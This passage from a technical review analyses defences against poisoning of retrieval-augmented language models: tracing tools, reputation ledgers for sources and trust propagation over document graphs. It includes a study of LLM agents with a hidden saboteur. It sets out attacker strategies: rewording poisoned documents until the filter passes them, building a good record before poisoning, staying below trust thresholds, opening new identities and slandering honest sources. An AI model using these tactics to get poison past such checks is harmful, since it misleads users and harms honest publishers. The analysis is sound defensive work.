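RAGForensics would check which texts support "Sam Altman". It would flag the news report and clear both planted passages. It would then fetch a replacement for the news report, flag that too if it named Altman, and continue until none of the five closest texts supported the correct answer. It would remove more genuine documents from a collection that covered the subject better.

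Its check for non-poisoned feedback would probably make matters worse. With the news report removed and the planted passages still in the prompt, the model would likely answer "Tim Cook". Because this differs from the reported answer, the system would attribute the reported answer to an attack. Even without planted passages, the system would reach the same conclusion if the model answered "I don't know", which it might do because it is instructed to when the documents contain no answer.

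RAGOrigin would do better on this question if the model could give the reported answer, that Altman runs OpenAI, without documents. RAGOrigin would then dismiss the report before blaming any text. This protection is lost for recent or obscure facts, which are among the main reasons to use retrieval. For those facts, RAGOrigin would give high scores to texts that closely match the question and strongly support the reported answer, and these are the best legitimate documents in the collection when that answer is correct.

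Neither paper tests this case. The RAGForensics experiments use only successful attacks, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude correct answers. They test reports that paraphrase the wrong answer and find little loss of accuracy, but the answer in those reports is still wrong. Cui and Liu assume that users report honestly.

The omission matters because false alarms can easily outnumber correct reports. In the earlier example of an honest source, a checker with a false-alarm rate of 10% rejected 135 of 1,000 answers, of which 95 were right and 40 wrong. Suppose a system sends all 135 to RAGOrigin, and asking the model without documents dismisses half of the 95 false alarms. The other 47 or so would each lower trust in at least one honest text. At a false-positive rate of 3% and five honest texts per report, the 40 wrong answers would add only about six wrongly blamed texts. With these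 invented numbers, most of the false distrust comes from false alarms, which the published rates leave out.

Tracing without a report avoids this dependence on the checker, but it can flag legitimate agreement between documents as an attack. Chen and colleagues propose TRACE, which examines the retrieved documents before the model answers and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several of them. Its false-alarm rate was 13% on ordinary clean retrievals, but 39% on 17 sets in which at least three legitimate passages supported the correct answer.

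Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could file false reports to get honest documents removed, and recommend that a person verify reports. A trust system would need that check before it blames any document, because accurately tracing a correct answer that was falsely reported as wrong leads to honest documents.

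## A reputation ledger for sources under flipped verdicts

After a checker judges an answer and a blame rule labels the documents behind it, the system has to turn the accumulated labels into a trust score for each source. Online marketplaces faced a similar task before retrieval systems did. In the reputation systems that Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) survey, the parties to a transaction rate each other, and the combined ratings help strangers decide whom to deal with. A retrieval system can treat each source as a seller and each label as a rating.

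Some of those labels will be wrong. The flip rate ε is the share of a source's labels that are the reverse of the truth. An honest source publishes no poison, so every bad label it receives is flipped, whether the checker raised a false alarm or the blame rule attributed another document's error to the source.

### Counting good and bad events

One simple scoring method comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. They count the good events g and the bad events h for each seller, and use a Beta distribution to describe how likely the seller is to behave well next time. A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as evidence accumulates. Its mean serves as the score:

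$$\frac{g+1}{g+h+2}.$$

A seller with no history scores 0.5. Seven good events and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. Seventy good events and ten bad ones give 0.87, closer to the observed share of 0.875 because the 1 added to the good events and the 2 added to the total matter less.

People and websites change, so Jøsang and Ismail also let old evidence fade. Before adding a new event, the system multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Suppose a seller behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, the score returns to 0.5, which is far too high for someone whose last 25 deals all went wrong. With λ = 0.9, the score is 0.14. But evidence of good behaviour fades too, and with this λ the good count can never exceed 10, so even a perfect seller can't score above 0.92.

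### From counts to a blocking decision

Kumar and Sahaym build a version of this idea into a gate that inspects each retrieved document before it reaches the model. A scorer reads the document and estimates p̂, the probability that it is poisoned, without knowing where it came from. Separately, a ledger keeps two numbers for each source: a, the faded count of "poisoned" labels, and b, the faded count of "benign" labels. A new label changes them as follows, where x is 1 for "poisoned" and 0 for "benign":

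$$a \leftarrow \lambda_a a + x, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda_b b + (1-x).$$

The ledger's estimate that the source's next document is bad is π = a/(a + b). It compares this with a base rate π₀, the share of poisoned documents that the system expects before it knows anything about a source. A new source starts with a small amount of invented evidence in that proportion. The comparison uses odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement:

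$$\kappa = \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A κ of 1 means the source's estimated risk equals the base rate. The ledger classifies a source as untrustworthy when κ is above 1 and trustworthy when it is below 1.

The blocking threshold also depends on ρ, which expresses how many times worse it is to admit a poisoned document than to block a clean one. If trust plays no part, the gate should block a document when the expected cost of admitting it, ρp̂, is at least the expected cost of blocking it, 1 − p̂. That gives a threshold of 1/(1 + ρ). The ledger multiplies the odds of p̂ by κ, so the gate blocks when

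$$\hat p \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+\rho\kappa}.$$

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the text and the source's record are independent pieces of evidence.

At ρ = 10, the threshold is 0.091 for a source with a κ of 1. Kumar and Sahaym keep κ between 0.25 and 20, so the threshold ranges from 0.286 down to 0.005. The gate therefore blocks a document with a p̂ of 0.3 even if its source has a perfect record, and admits one with a p̂ of 0.004 even if its source has a terrible record. This limits how much a source can gain from a good reputation and how much harm false distrust can do.

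In 12 of the 26 test conditions, the ledger made no difference because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. The gate made the same decisions with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the cost-based threshold and the trust-adjusted threshold. When scores are less extreme, false distrust does more harm, but a useful record also helps more.

### When bad evidence fades more slowly

Kumar and Sahaym make bad evidence fade more slowly than good, with λ_a = 0.995 and λ_b = 0.98, to stop an attacker from quickly making up for a few poisoned documents with harmless ones.

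The long-run effect follows from the update rule. Suppose a share p of a source's labels are bad. On average, each label adds p to a, while fading removes 0.5% of a. The two balance when 0.005a = p, so a settles at 200p. In the same way, b loses 2% per label and gains 1 − p, so it settles at 50(1 − p). The long-run share of bad evidence is therefore

$$\pi_\infty = \frac{200p}{200p + 50(1-p)} = \frac{4p}{1+3p}.$$

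If good and bad labels faded from the ledger at the same rate, the share would be p. Bad labels last four times as long as good ones, which multiplies the odds by four.

An honest source with flip rate ε has the same record as an attacker who poisons a share p = ε of its documents and whose labels are all accurate, so the ledger treats the two alike. An honest source becomes distrusted when π∞ exceeds π₀. With equal forgetting this happens at ε = π₀, and with the slower fading at

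$$\varepsilon = \frac{\pi_0}{4-3\pi_0}.$$

Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on data in which 34.3% of the candidate documents were poisoned. At that base rate, slower fading lowers the tolerable flip rate from 0.343 to 0.115. Their software uses a default base rate of 0.05, which they describe as hypothetical. At that rate, the tolerable flip rate with slower fading is 0.013.

#### The source with 13.5% bad verdicts

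The honest source from the earlier arithmetic received bad verdicts on 13.5% of its answers under the simplest blame rule, which exceeds the 11.5% limit. The table applies the ledger's formulas to that source and three others from the same example, with π₀ = 0.343 and ρ = 10. These calculations are illustrative and do not appear in the preprint.

| Source | Bad labels | κ, equal forgetting | Threshold | κ, bad evidence fades slowly | Threshold |
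|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, 10% false alarms | 10% | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.85 | 0.105 |
| Honest, wrong 5% of the time | 13.5% | 0.30 | 0.251 | 1.20 | 0.077 |
| Honest, often retrieved beside poison | 37.3% | 1.14 | 0.081 | 4.56 | 0.021 |
| Poisoning source | 52% | 2.08 | 0.046 | 8.30 | 0.012 |

With equal forgetting, the honest source in the second row remains trusted, and the gate admits its documents up to a p̂ of 0.251. With the slower fading, it is distrusted and its threshold drops to 0.077, so documents with a p̂ between 0.077 and 0.251 now fail. The new threshold is only modestly below the 0.091 for a source with a κ of 1. The source that often appears beside poison is distrusted under both settings, so equal forgetting doesn't fix a bad blame rule.

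Real checkers would often push an honest source past the limit. For a source that is wrong 5% of the time, all three measured mathematics checkers discussed earlier give bad-verdict rates above the limit of 0.115. So do three of the four judge setups tested on HaluEval, all except the judge that had a reference answer. With equal forgetting and a limit of 0.343, only AceMath-7B-RM and the judge that saw just the question and the answer would cause the source to be distrusted.

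The base rate matters even more. At π₀ = 0.05, the honest source has a κ of 2.97 with equal forgetting and 11.9 with slower fading. The poisoning source reaches the cap of 20 either way, so the cap hides part of the difference between the two sources. A collection with little poison would need an even lower base rate. At 0.001 with slower fading, the ledger would rate any source with more than about one flipped label in 4,000 as untrustworthy.

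The ledger goes wrong because it compares a source's rate of bad labels, which includes labelling errors, with a base rate that leaves them out. If the labels were accurate and only 0.1% of documents were poisoned, a source with 13.5% bad labels would be alarming.

#### A failure that takes hundreds of verdicts

The honest source would lose its standing slowly. Suppose it starts with a clean record (a = 0, b = 50) and then receives 13.5% bad labels. After 100 labels, its κ would be about 0.46, and it would still be comfortably trusted. On average, κ would pass 1 only after about 360 labels, because the bad count takes far longer than the good count to reach its final level. An operator who tried the ledger on 100 labels per source would probably conclude that it tolerated the checker's errors.

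These figures describe the average path. The number of bad labels varies by chance, so a source with a long-run κ of 1.20 would sometimes drop back below 1. A ranking or block list based on the sign of the difference would then change for no reason the publisher could see.

### Losing trust and earning it back

Kumar and Sahaym also derive how many labels in a row it takes to change a source's standing. With equal forgetting at 0.98, the total evidence can't exceed 50, and it gets within 5% of that after 149 labels. A source with a full record of good labels has b = 50 and a = 0. After n bad labels,

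$$a = 50\,(1-0.98^n), \qquad b = 50 \times 0.98^n,$$

and trust ends when a/b reaches the base-rate odds, 0.343/0.657 = 0.522. That takes 21 labels. Recovery from the opposite extreme, a = 50 and b = 0, requires 53 good labels in a row.

The figure of 53 applies to a source whose whole record is bad. A source that has just crossed the threshold after 21 bad labels would cross back after one good label, so recovery is slow only for a source that is well past the threshold.

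The next table compares the two kinds of forgetting at π₀ = 0.343. The 19 comes from Kumar and Sahaym's simulation. The other figures are illustrative calculations from their formulas, and those in the last two rows are for the average path.

| | Equal forgetting | Bad evidence fades slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Bad labels in a row that end full trust | 21 | 19 |
| Good labels in a row that end full distrust | 53 | 407 |
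| Labels needed if 10% of them are bad | about 65 | about 790 |
| Labels needed if 13.5% of them are bad | about 71 | never |

With slower fading, the ledger catches a trusted source only two labels sooner after it suddenly turns bad, but a fully distrusted source takes about eight times as long to recover. Slower fading helps mainly against attackers who mix a little poison with a lot of honest material. At the lower base rate of 0.05, three bad labels in a row end full trust, so false alarms alone could easily end it.

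The last row is the most worrying for an honest publisher. Suppose an attack or a faulty judge has given its site a thoroughly bad record. Even after the problem is fixed and the checker returns to its normal error rates, 13.5% bad labels are enough to keep the site distrusted indefinitely.

#### Can a distrusted source still earn good labels?

These counts assume that each source keeps receiving labels. Evidence fades only when a source receives another label, not over time, so a source's record stays the same while nobody retrieves it.

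How serious this is depends on where the system applies trust. Kumar and Sahaym apply it after retrieval, so a distrusted source is still retrieved, and documents with a low enough p̂ still get through. In a system that ranks by trust, such as Li and Chen's, the source may not reach the prompt.

Suppose a site used to contribute to 100 checked answers a month and now contributes to five. At that rate, it would take 11 months to collect 53 good labels and almost seven years to collect 407. The system may also now use the site only for obscure questions that have no better-ranked source, and checkers tend to make more mistakes on those questions.

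If evidence lost weight as time passed, an unused source's reputation would move back towards neutral, but so would that of an attacker who waited. An operator could instead send a few documents from distrusted sources to a reviewer, whose labels would update the sources' records without exposing users to the documents. The gate has an optional middle zone in which it escalates a document for review instead of admitting or blocking it, but the main experiments don't use it.

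### Slandering and on-off attacks

Attackers can exploit a reputation system by lying about others or by managing their own record. A slandering attacker gives false bad ratings to an honest participant. An on-off attacker behaves well to build trust, misbehaves for a while, and often returns to good behaviour before its score falls too far.

#### False reports on top of false alarms

*Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) warns that people often give ratings strategically. It cites research on eBay that found a strong correlation between the ratings buyers and sellers gave each other, which suggested that users were returning favours and retaliating. In a retrieval system, a publisher could report answers as wrong when they are based on a competitor's pages.

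A checker's ordinary errors make it easier to slander a source. Suppose a source is never wrong and receives 1,000 labels, with π₀ = 0.343 and bad evidence fading more slowly than good. If the checker makes no errors, an attacker must add about 131 false reports to raise the bad share to the limit of 0.115. If the checker has a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 18 are enough. With equal forgetting, the attacker would need about 523 reports without checker errors and about 370 with the 10% rate. These are again illustrative calculations, and they assume that every report counts as much as a checker's verdict.

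Jøsang and Ismail address unreliable raters by discounting each rating according to the rater's reputation. A rater with a thousand positive marks and no negative ones counts almost fully, while one with no record has no effect. That would stop an attacker from slandering a site with newly created accounts. But to give users a reputation, the system needs a second check on whether their earlier reports were true.

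Discounting labels doesn't help when they all come from one unreliable judge. Halving the weight of every label halves both a and b in the long run, which leaves their ratio and κ unchanged. Weights matter only if the system also has labels from other raters, or keeps some starting evidence that doesn't fade.

#### Building a record to spend it later

Jøsang and Ismail describe an eBay case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales beforehand. The sale failed because the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, not because of the reputation system.

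Forgetting is the ledger's main protection against this. Without it, a source with 1,000 good labels could publish more than 500 documents that received bad labels before losing trust at π₀ = 0.343. Forgetting cuts that number to about 20, however long the source's good record. But only labelled documents count, so if the operator checks one answer in ten, the attacker could get roughly 200 poisoned answers through before losing trust, and more if the checker misses some.

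A cautious attacker can stay below the limit permanently. With the earlier checker, which has a 10% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, a source that is wrong 2% of the time receives 11.4% bad labels, just under the 11.5% limit. The ledger would therefore trust an attacker who poisons one answer in 50 and distrust an honest source that is wrong one time in 20. Equal forgetting would keep the honest source trusted, but an attacker could then be wrong on about a third of its answers and remain trusted too. The better choice depends on whether the operator expects more patient attackers or more mistaken verdicts.

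Kumar and Sahaym included one test of a source that had built up a good record. Their attacker repeatedly changed words in each poisoned document until the scorer accepted it. All the retrieved poisoned documents from this source passed the gate, compared with 97% under ordinary source records. The difference is small mainly because the attacker had already defeated the scorer, so a good reputation could add little.

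An attacker who gets caught can also open a new account. Jøsang and Ismail list this as a known weakness of reputation systems and assume that nobody can change identity in theirs. A new source in the ledger starts with a κ of 1, which is better than the wrongly distrusted honest source's 1.20. An established publisher can't easily abandon its name to get the same benefit. Kumar and Sahaym leave the problem to whoever verifies the identities of sources.

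### Simulated errors and a filter that graded itself

Kumar and Sahaym tested the complete gate only with error-free labels (ε = 0), taken from the known truth about each document, so their tests don't show how well the gate works when labels are flipped. They also simulated the human reviewer.

The tests also don't show that source trust helps to detect poison. In the test data, all poisoned documents come from attacker sources and all clean ones from honest sources, so the source's name is enough to label a document correctly. The data include none of the cases that are difficult for a ledger, such as an honest site with one altered page. Kumar and Sahaym say that none of their trust figures is a detection result.

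They also ran simulations in which the flip rate varied, but their preprint doesn't show how trust changed over time in those runs. One appendix points to the results section for these paths, but they aren't there, and according to another appendix, most of the runs are available only in the released files. Readers can check the limits of 0.115 and 0.013 by hand from the formula, but they can't judge the speed or spread of demotion in the simulation from the text.

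One of those runs comes close to a closed feedback loop. In an earlier version of the work, the system updated trust using the filter's own decisions. A reviewer objected that such a system could reinforce its mistakes. If the filter wrongly flagged a legitimate document, trust in the source would fall, and the lower trust would affect the next decision. Kumar and Sahaym accepted the point and now require labels independent of the filter. When they fed the filter's verdicts back into the ledger in simulation, the ledger eventually demoted every honest source.

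They give no numbers for this result, and it may depend strongly on the settings. Their filter blocked 2.6% of clean documents on average across the four collections in their main comparison. At a base rate of 0.05, this is above the limit of 1.3%, so false blocks would push an honest source into distrust, which would lower its threshold and cause more false blocks. At a base rate of 0.343, the limit is 11.5%, so a source that started with 2.6% bad labels would gain trust on average. The simulation used invented scorer behaviour, so its filter may have made many more errors than the real one.

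### Language models and people as bookkeepers

A direct test of false distrust would use an LLM judge's verdicts on a retrieval system's answers to update trust in each source, then track trust in honest sources over many questions. None of the defences Kumar and Sahaym surveyed tracks trust in individual sources with a defined channel for feedback. The decentralised retrieval system described earlier updates its source scores without using verdicts on answers.

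Ceraku's *RAG-H* describes a feedback loop in which people give the verdicts instead of an automatic judge. The system helps security analysts search reports about cyberattacks and tracks how often they confirm or reject documents from each source. Sources that they regularly confirm gain reputation, so their documents rank higher in later searches. The analysts check evidence as part of their normal work, so their feedback should be better than most automatic verdicts, though an analyst in a hurry can still reject a correct report.

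In a test on a small poisoned collection, the median share of poisoned documents among the five retrieved fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4. The test used all the defences together, including checks on new documents and a score for how well other reports support each one, so it doesn't show how much the analysts' feedback contributed.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a reputation ledger with language models, in negotiations instead of retrieval. Five agents bargained over a project with five issues, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had a secret goal of making the talks fail. The same agents played 20 games in a row, and each carried over only a trust score for each of the others.

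In one version, the model only counted the good actions (such as a compromise) and bad actions (such as an unexplained change of position) it had observed from each of the others after each game. Ordinary code then added these to the earlier counts, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, and computed the score as the mean of the Beta distribution. In two other versions, the model worked out the score itself, either from a fixed list of criteria or from its own criteria.

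Sarker and colleagues counted a detection when an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than every other agent. In the main setting, where the honest agents included two hard bargainers, the Beta version, which leaves the arithmetic to code, detected the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments, depending on the model and its instructions. The other versions did better with one model and worse with the other. With free criteria, Gemini-2.5-Flash detected the saboteur 98% of the time and Grok-4.1-Fast 75% to 89%. With the fixed list, Grok did better than Gemini. The Beta version's results were the most dependable, though not always the best.

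In the remaining 5% to 10% of assessments, the Beta version scored at least one honest agent no higher than the saboteur. This form of false distrust occurred even though the models could read the full public record of every game.

Another weakness of the scores was that trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the neutral starting value of 0.5, while average trust in the honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The models reported far less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about the others. Comparing the agents' scores would usually have identified the saboteur, but a ledger with a fixed threshold that blocked only agents with clearly bad records would probably have let it continue.

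Knowing whom to distrust also didn't lead to better decisions by itself. In the setting with one hard bargainer, Grok-4.1-Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores, 35.5% with the Beta scores but no instructions for using them, and 68.5% with both scores and instructions. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained little from the instructions. A gate that applies κ through a formula avoids this problem, but a retrieval system that only prints a trust score beside each document in the prompt may have it.

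## Spreading noisy feedback across related documents

A ledger can update its trust in a source only from labels on that source's own documents, and in a large collection most documents will never be labelled. Li and Chen's TrustPropRAG uses each label to adjust trust in related documents too. If feedback marks a news article as reliable, the system raises trust in the articles that support it and lowers trust in those that contradict it, even when the label is wrong.

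The method adapts label propagation, a way of classifying many items when only a few have labels. According to *DynLP* (2026), Zhu and colleagues connected similar items in a graph and looked for values that differed as little as possible between neighbours, as measured by a quadratic function. Qian, Li and Wang (2025) applied a related idea to RAG in ClaimTrust, which spreads trust over 965 supporting or contradicting relations among claims from political news articles. Li and Chen anchor the graph with feedback because relations show which documents agree, but not which are right.

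### The graph and the two losses

Each document is a node in the graph. A supportive edge joins two documents that should have similar trust, and a contradictory edge joins two that should not both be trusted. The system adds a supportive edge between any two documents from the same source. It also runs a small entailment model on every pair of documents and adds the corresponding edge if the model classifies the pair as supportive or contradictory. The weight w of such an edge is the model's confidence, between 0 and 1.

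The system then chooses the trust scores τ of all documents together. The first of its two loss terms measures how badly the scores fit the edges:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{\text{supportive}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2 + \sum_{\text{contradictory}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2.$$

The first sum is zero when supporting documents have equal scores. The second is zero when the scores of contradicting documents add up to 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do, but so do 0.5 and 0.5. The other loss term measures how far the scores are from the feedback:

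$$L_{\text{fb}} = \sum_{\text{labelled}} (\tau_i-y_i)^2,$$

where y is 0.9 for a document with a "reliable" label and 0.1 for one with an "unreliable" label. The system minimises L_pair + λL_fb, with λ set to 1 in the experiments. It does this by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the scores a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and brings any score that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.

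The scores start between 0.3 and 0.7, and a document starts higher if it has more supportive edges. If every connected part of the graph contains at least one label, there is only one best solution and the starting scores don't affect it. The starting scores do matter in parts without labels, where a group of planted documents that support one another would start with above-average trust. Voting among sources has the same weakness.

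### Three honest documents and one wrong label

Suppose documents A, B and C are all honest. A supports B and B supports C, both with weight 1, but there is no edge between A and C. A has a wrong label of 0, C has a correct label of 1, and B has no label. (This example is an illustration and does not appear in Li and Chen's paper. It uses 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9 to keep the numbers simple.) With a, b and c as the three trust scores, the loss is

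$$(a-b)^2+(b-c)^2+a^2+(c-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = b/2, b = (a + c)/2 and c = (b + 1)/2. The solution is a = 0.25, b = 0.50 and c = 0.75.

| Document | Label | Trust from its own label only | Trust with the graph | Trust with the graph if A's label were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | None | None | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The neighbours reduce the error on A by raising its trust from 0 to 0.25, but their own trust falls. B's trust ends up 0.50 lower than it would with a correct label on A, and C's ends up 0.25 lower. The wrong label lowers the three documents' combined trust by 1.5 points, compared with 1 point if it had affected only A.

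Li and Chen prove a lemma about this decline. If a label changes, the trust of a document d edges away changes by at most a constant times q^d, where

$$q = \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}$$

and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. In the example, κ is about 5.8 and q about 0.41. The lemma then limits the effect of A's label to 1.71 on A, 0.71 on B and 0.29 on C, and the actual effects are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The influence of an incorrect edge fades with distance too.

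The lemma gives an upper limit, which can be loose when labels are scarce. If C had no label, nothing would counteract the wrong label on A, and all three documents would get a trust of 0 regardless of distance.

Distance also offers little protection from wrong labels within a source, because every document there has an edge to every other. If these edges all have the same weight and no other edges affect the result, each unlabelled document's trust score is exactly the average of the source's labels, and each labelled document's score is nearly the same. Within a source, TrustPropRAG therefore works much like the per-source counts in a ledger. If a site has ten pages and its only label is wrongly negative, all ten pages get a trust score of 0.1.

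#### When a contradiction spreads the error

Contradictory edges can turn a judge's missed error into distrust of a genuine document. Suppose a judge accepts a false answer, and the planted document it came from gets a "reliable" label, with y = 0.9. If a genuine, unlabelled document contradicts the planted one and has no other edges, it gets a trust of 0.1.

The edges can also be wrong, even when all the labels are right. Two factual documents with correct labels of 0.9 would each drop to 0.63 if the entailment model wrongly classified them as contradictory with full confidence. In the experiments, 35% of the contradictory edges on MS MARCO and 31% on Natural Questions joined two documents that were both factual or both false.

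### From trust scores to answers

TrustPropRAG uses the trust scores to select documents and to label them in the prompt. It ranks documents by the rule described earlier, with a weight of 0.6 on trust and 0.4 on similarity to the question, and puts the top five into the prompt. Each document appears with its trust score and is tagged "high" if the score is at least 0.7, "low" if it is at most 0.3 and "medium" otherwise. The prompt also includes an instruction to strongly prefer high-trust documents and to ignore or discount low-trust ones because they may contain deliberate misinformation.

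An honest document that is distrusted can therefore be left out of the prompt or included with a warning. With feedback values of 0.1 and 0.9, the three documents in the example would have scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. A would get the "low" tag. B's score would be 0.4 lower than if A's label had been correct, which would hurt its ranking as much as a 0.6 drop in similarity.

### What propagation added

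Li and Chen tested TrustPropRAG on 300 questions each from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For half of the questions, they followed the PoisonedRAG method to generate documents that contradict the correct answer. The collections had 805, 893 and 1,037 documents. In the main experiments, a random 30% of the documents had labels. These labels came from the known status of each document, not from user feedback.

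The main measure was exact match, the share of answers that contain the correct answer, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization. TrustPropRAG's score, averaged over three language models, was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than that of the best competing method, depending on the dataset and retriever. Of its top five documents, 77% to 96% were factual, compared with 38% to 57% for the other methods.

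The second measure probably exaggerates the benefit, because it counts a factual document as a success even if it has nothing to do with the question. The collections contain fewer than four documents per question, so the top five will usually include documents that belong to other questions. Exact match is a better measure of whether the system became more useful.

TrustPropRAG was also given labels showing the status of nearly a third of the documents, while the competing methods had no labels. To separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of spreading them, Li and Chen tested a version without the graph that boosted documents with positive labels and removed those with negative ones. The results below are for MS MARCO and Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini.

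| System | Exact match | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.31 | 51% |
| Labels without propagation | 0.36 | 62% |
| Propagation, entailment edges only | 0.44 | 79% |
| Propagation, all edges | 0.49 | 92% |

Propagation accounts for 0.13 of the total gain of 0.18. Most of that remains without the source edges, even though the entailment model often got the relations wrong and found only about a fifth of the contradictory pairs. In a separate test on MS MARCO with Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding trust scores to the prompt raised exact match from 0.41 to 0.46, on top of the gain from better ranking.

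Li and Chen also tested the methods on 100 questions whose web search results conflicted naturally. TrustPropRAG scored 0.59 and the best competing method scored 0.56, a difference of three questions, which is too small to show a reliable advantage.

The graph would be hard to build for a large collection. Comparing the roughly 537,000 pairs of documents in the TriviaQA collection took 18 minutes on one graphics card. At the same speed, comparing every pair among a million documents would take about 30 years. An operator would have to limit comparisons to documents on similar subjects, which would probably leave more parts of the graph without labels.

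### When 40% of the labels are wrong

Li and Chen tested the effect of noise by flipping some of the labels at random, so a factual document could be labelled "unreliable" and a false one "reliable". They varied both the accuracy of the labels, from 60% to 100%, and the share of documents that were labelled. Even at 60% accuracy, exact match was higher than without feedback, whatever share of the documents had labels.

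This is plausible because a label that is right 60% of the time still carries some information. Consider an honest source and a source that publishes only false documents, each with many labels. If a random share ε of the labels is flipped, the honest source's labels average 0.9 − 0.8ε and the false source's average 0.1 + 0.8ε. The flips multiply the gap by 1 − 2ε, which is the earlier factor 1 − m − f with m = f = ε. The table shows the effect on the ranking if each document's trust equalled its source's average. These figures, and later ones in this discussion about invented sources, are illustrative calculations that do not appear in the paper.

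| Labels flipped | Trust in honest source | Trust in false source | Gap | Similarity lead a false document needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If similarity runs from 0 to 1, a false document can't outrank an honest one when all the labels are correct. With 40% of the labels flipped, a false document can outrank an honest one with a similarity lead of only 0.24, though the honest document still has higher trust. The tags in the prompt stop helping sooner, once more than 25% of the labels are flipped, because both sources are then tagged "medium" and the model can tell them apart only by the numbers.

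These averages hold only when a source has many labels. At a flip rate of 40%, an honest source with five labels has a 32% chance of receiving more wrong labels than right ones. The chance is 15% with 25 labels and 2% with 101. When most of the labels are wrong, propagation gives the whole source, including its unlabelled pages, a trust below 0.5.

Experiments with ordinary label propagation show a similar dependence on the number of labels. De Aquino Afonso and Berton (2020), in *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning*, flipped labels in several sets of 1,500 items. On artificial images of the digit 1, with 35% of the labels flipped, the method classified 80% of items correctly when it had labels for 10% of them. With labels for only 1%, it classified 62% correctly, slightly below the 65% accuracy of the labels themselves. The graph also has to match the true classes.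 On photographs of objects, which were harder to separate, the same method reached only 67% even with labels for 10% of the items.

### How far the robustness goes

Li and Chen conclude that TrustPropRAG is robust to noisy feedback, based on tests with one dataset, MS MARCO, and one answering model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their other experiments, which used correct labels, found consistent gains across six models. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but that may not hold when feedback is noisy.

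The test also measures only the accuracy of the answers. Li and Chen do not report how many factual documents ended up with low trust, so the rate of false distrust is unknown. Accuracy can improve despite false distrust, because when two honest documents support the correct answer, one can be dropped from the prompt without changing the result. The publisher of that document would still lose its readers, and the system would have less evidence left if the other document disappeared.

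#### Errors that cluster

The flips were random, but real errors in judging an answer or tracing it to its documents can affect some sources more than others. Suppose there are ten honest sources with equal numbers of labels, and 10% of all their labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, each source averages 0.82. If they all fall on one source, perhaps a news site that the judge has too little information about, that source averages 0.10 and the others 0.90. The labels are 90% accurate in both cases, far better than the 60% in the noise test. But in the second case, the graph gives every page of an honest site the same trust as a false document.

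Both of TrustPropRAG's losses are squared differences. De Aquino Afonso and Berton cite an earlier result that squared loss tolerates only uniform label noise, where every item is equally likely to have a wrong label.

There is some direct evidence that a language model's labelling errors do more harm in a graph than random errors. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label the items in ten graphs. They trained a neural network that classifies each item partly by its neighbours, once with the model's errors and once with the same number of random errors. The model's errors lowered accuracy more on nine of the ten graphs. On a graph of history books, where 32% of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 83.2% with correct labels, 82.4% with random errors and 66.5% with the model's errors.

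For example, GPT-4o-mini put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". It would probably make the same mistake with similar books, which are likely to be neighbours in the graph, so their labels would reinforce the error instead of correcting it. Kim and colleagues tested neural networks with several categories, not trust scores, so the size of the effect may differ for TrustPropRAG.

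Deliberate errors can be even worse. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) flipped three well-chosen labels and reduced the accuracy of label propagation on images of two digits from 98% to 50%, no better than guessing.

#### Sources that never mix

The simulated sources also made the task easier. MS MARCO and Natural Questions do not record where a document came from, so Li and Chen divided the documents into source groups that each contained only factual or only false documents. In the noise test, a wrong label on a factual document was therefore always averaged with labels from other factual documents, which is when averaging works best.

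A real site can contain both honest and altered pages. For example, an attacker might edit one page of a 20-page wiki. If that page is correctly labelled "unreliable", five honest pages are correctly labelled "reliable", and all the edges have weight 1, the unlabelled honest pages get a trust of 0.77, which is slightly too low. But the altered page gets 0.73, so the prompt presents it to the model as a high-trust document even though the feedback identified it correctly. More weight on the feedback loss would lower that score, but it would also make each document follow its own label more closely when the label is wrong.

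An attacker could also use the edges to harm an honest site. A planted page that repeats several of the site's true statements might get supportive edges to the site's pages. When feedback later lowers trust in the planted page, trust in the honest pages would fall too. Li and Chen did not test an attacker who knows how the graph works.

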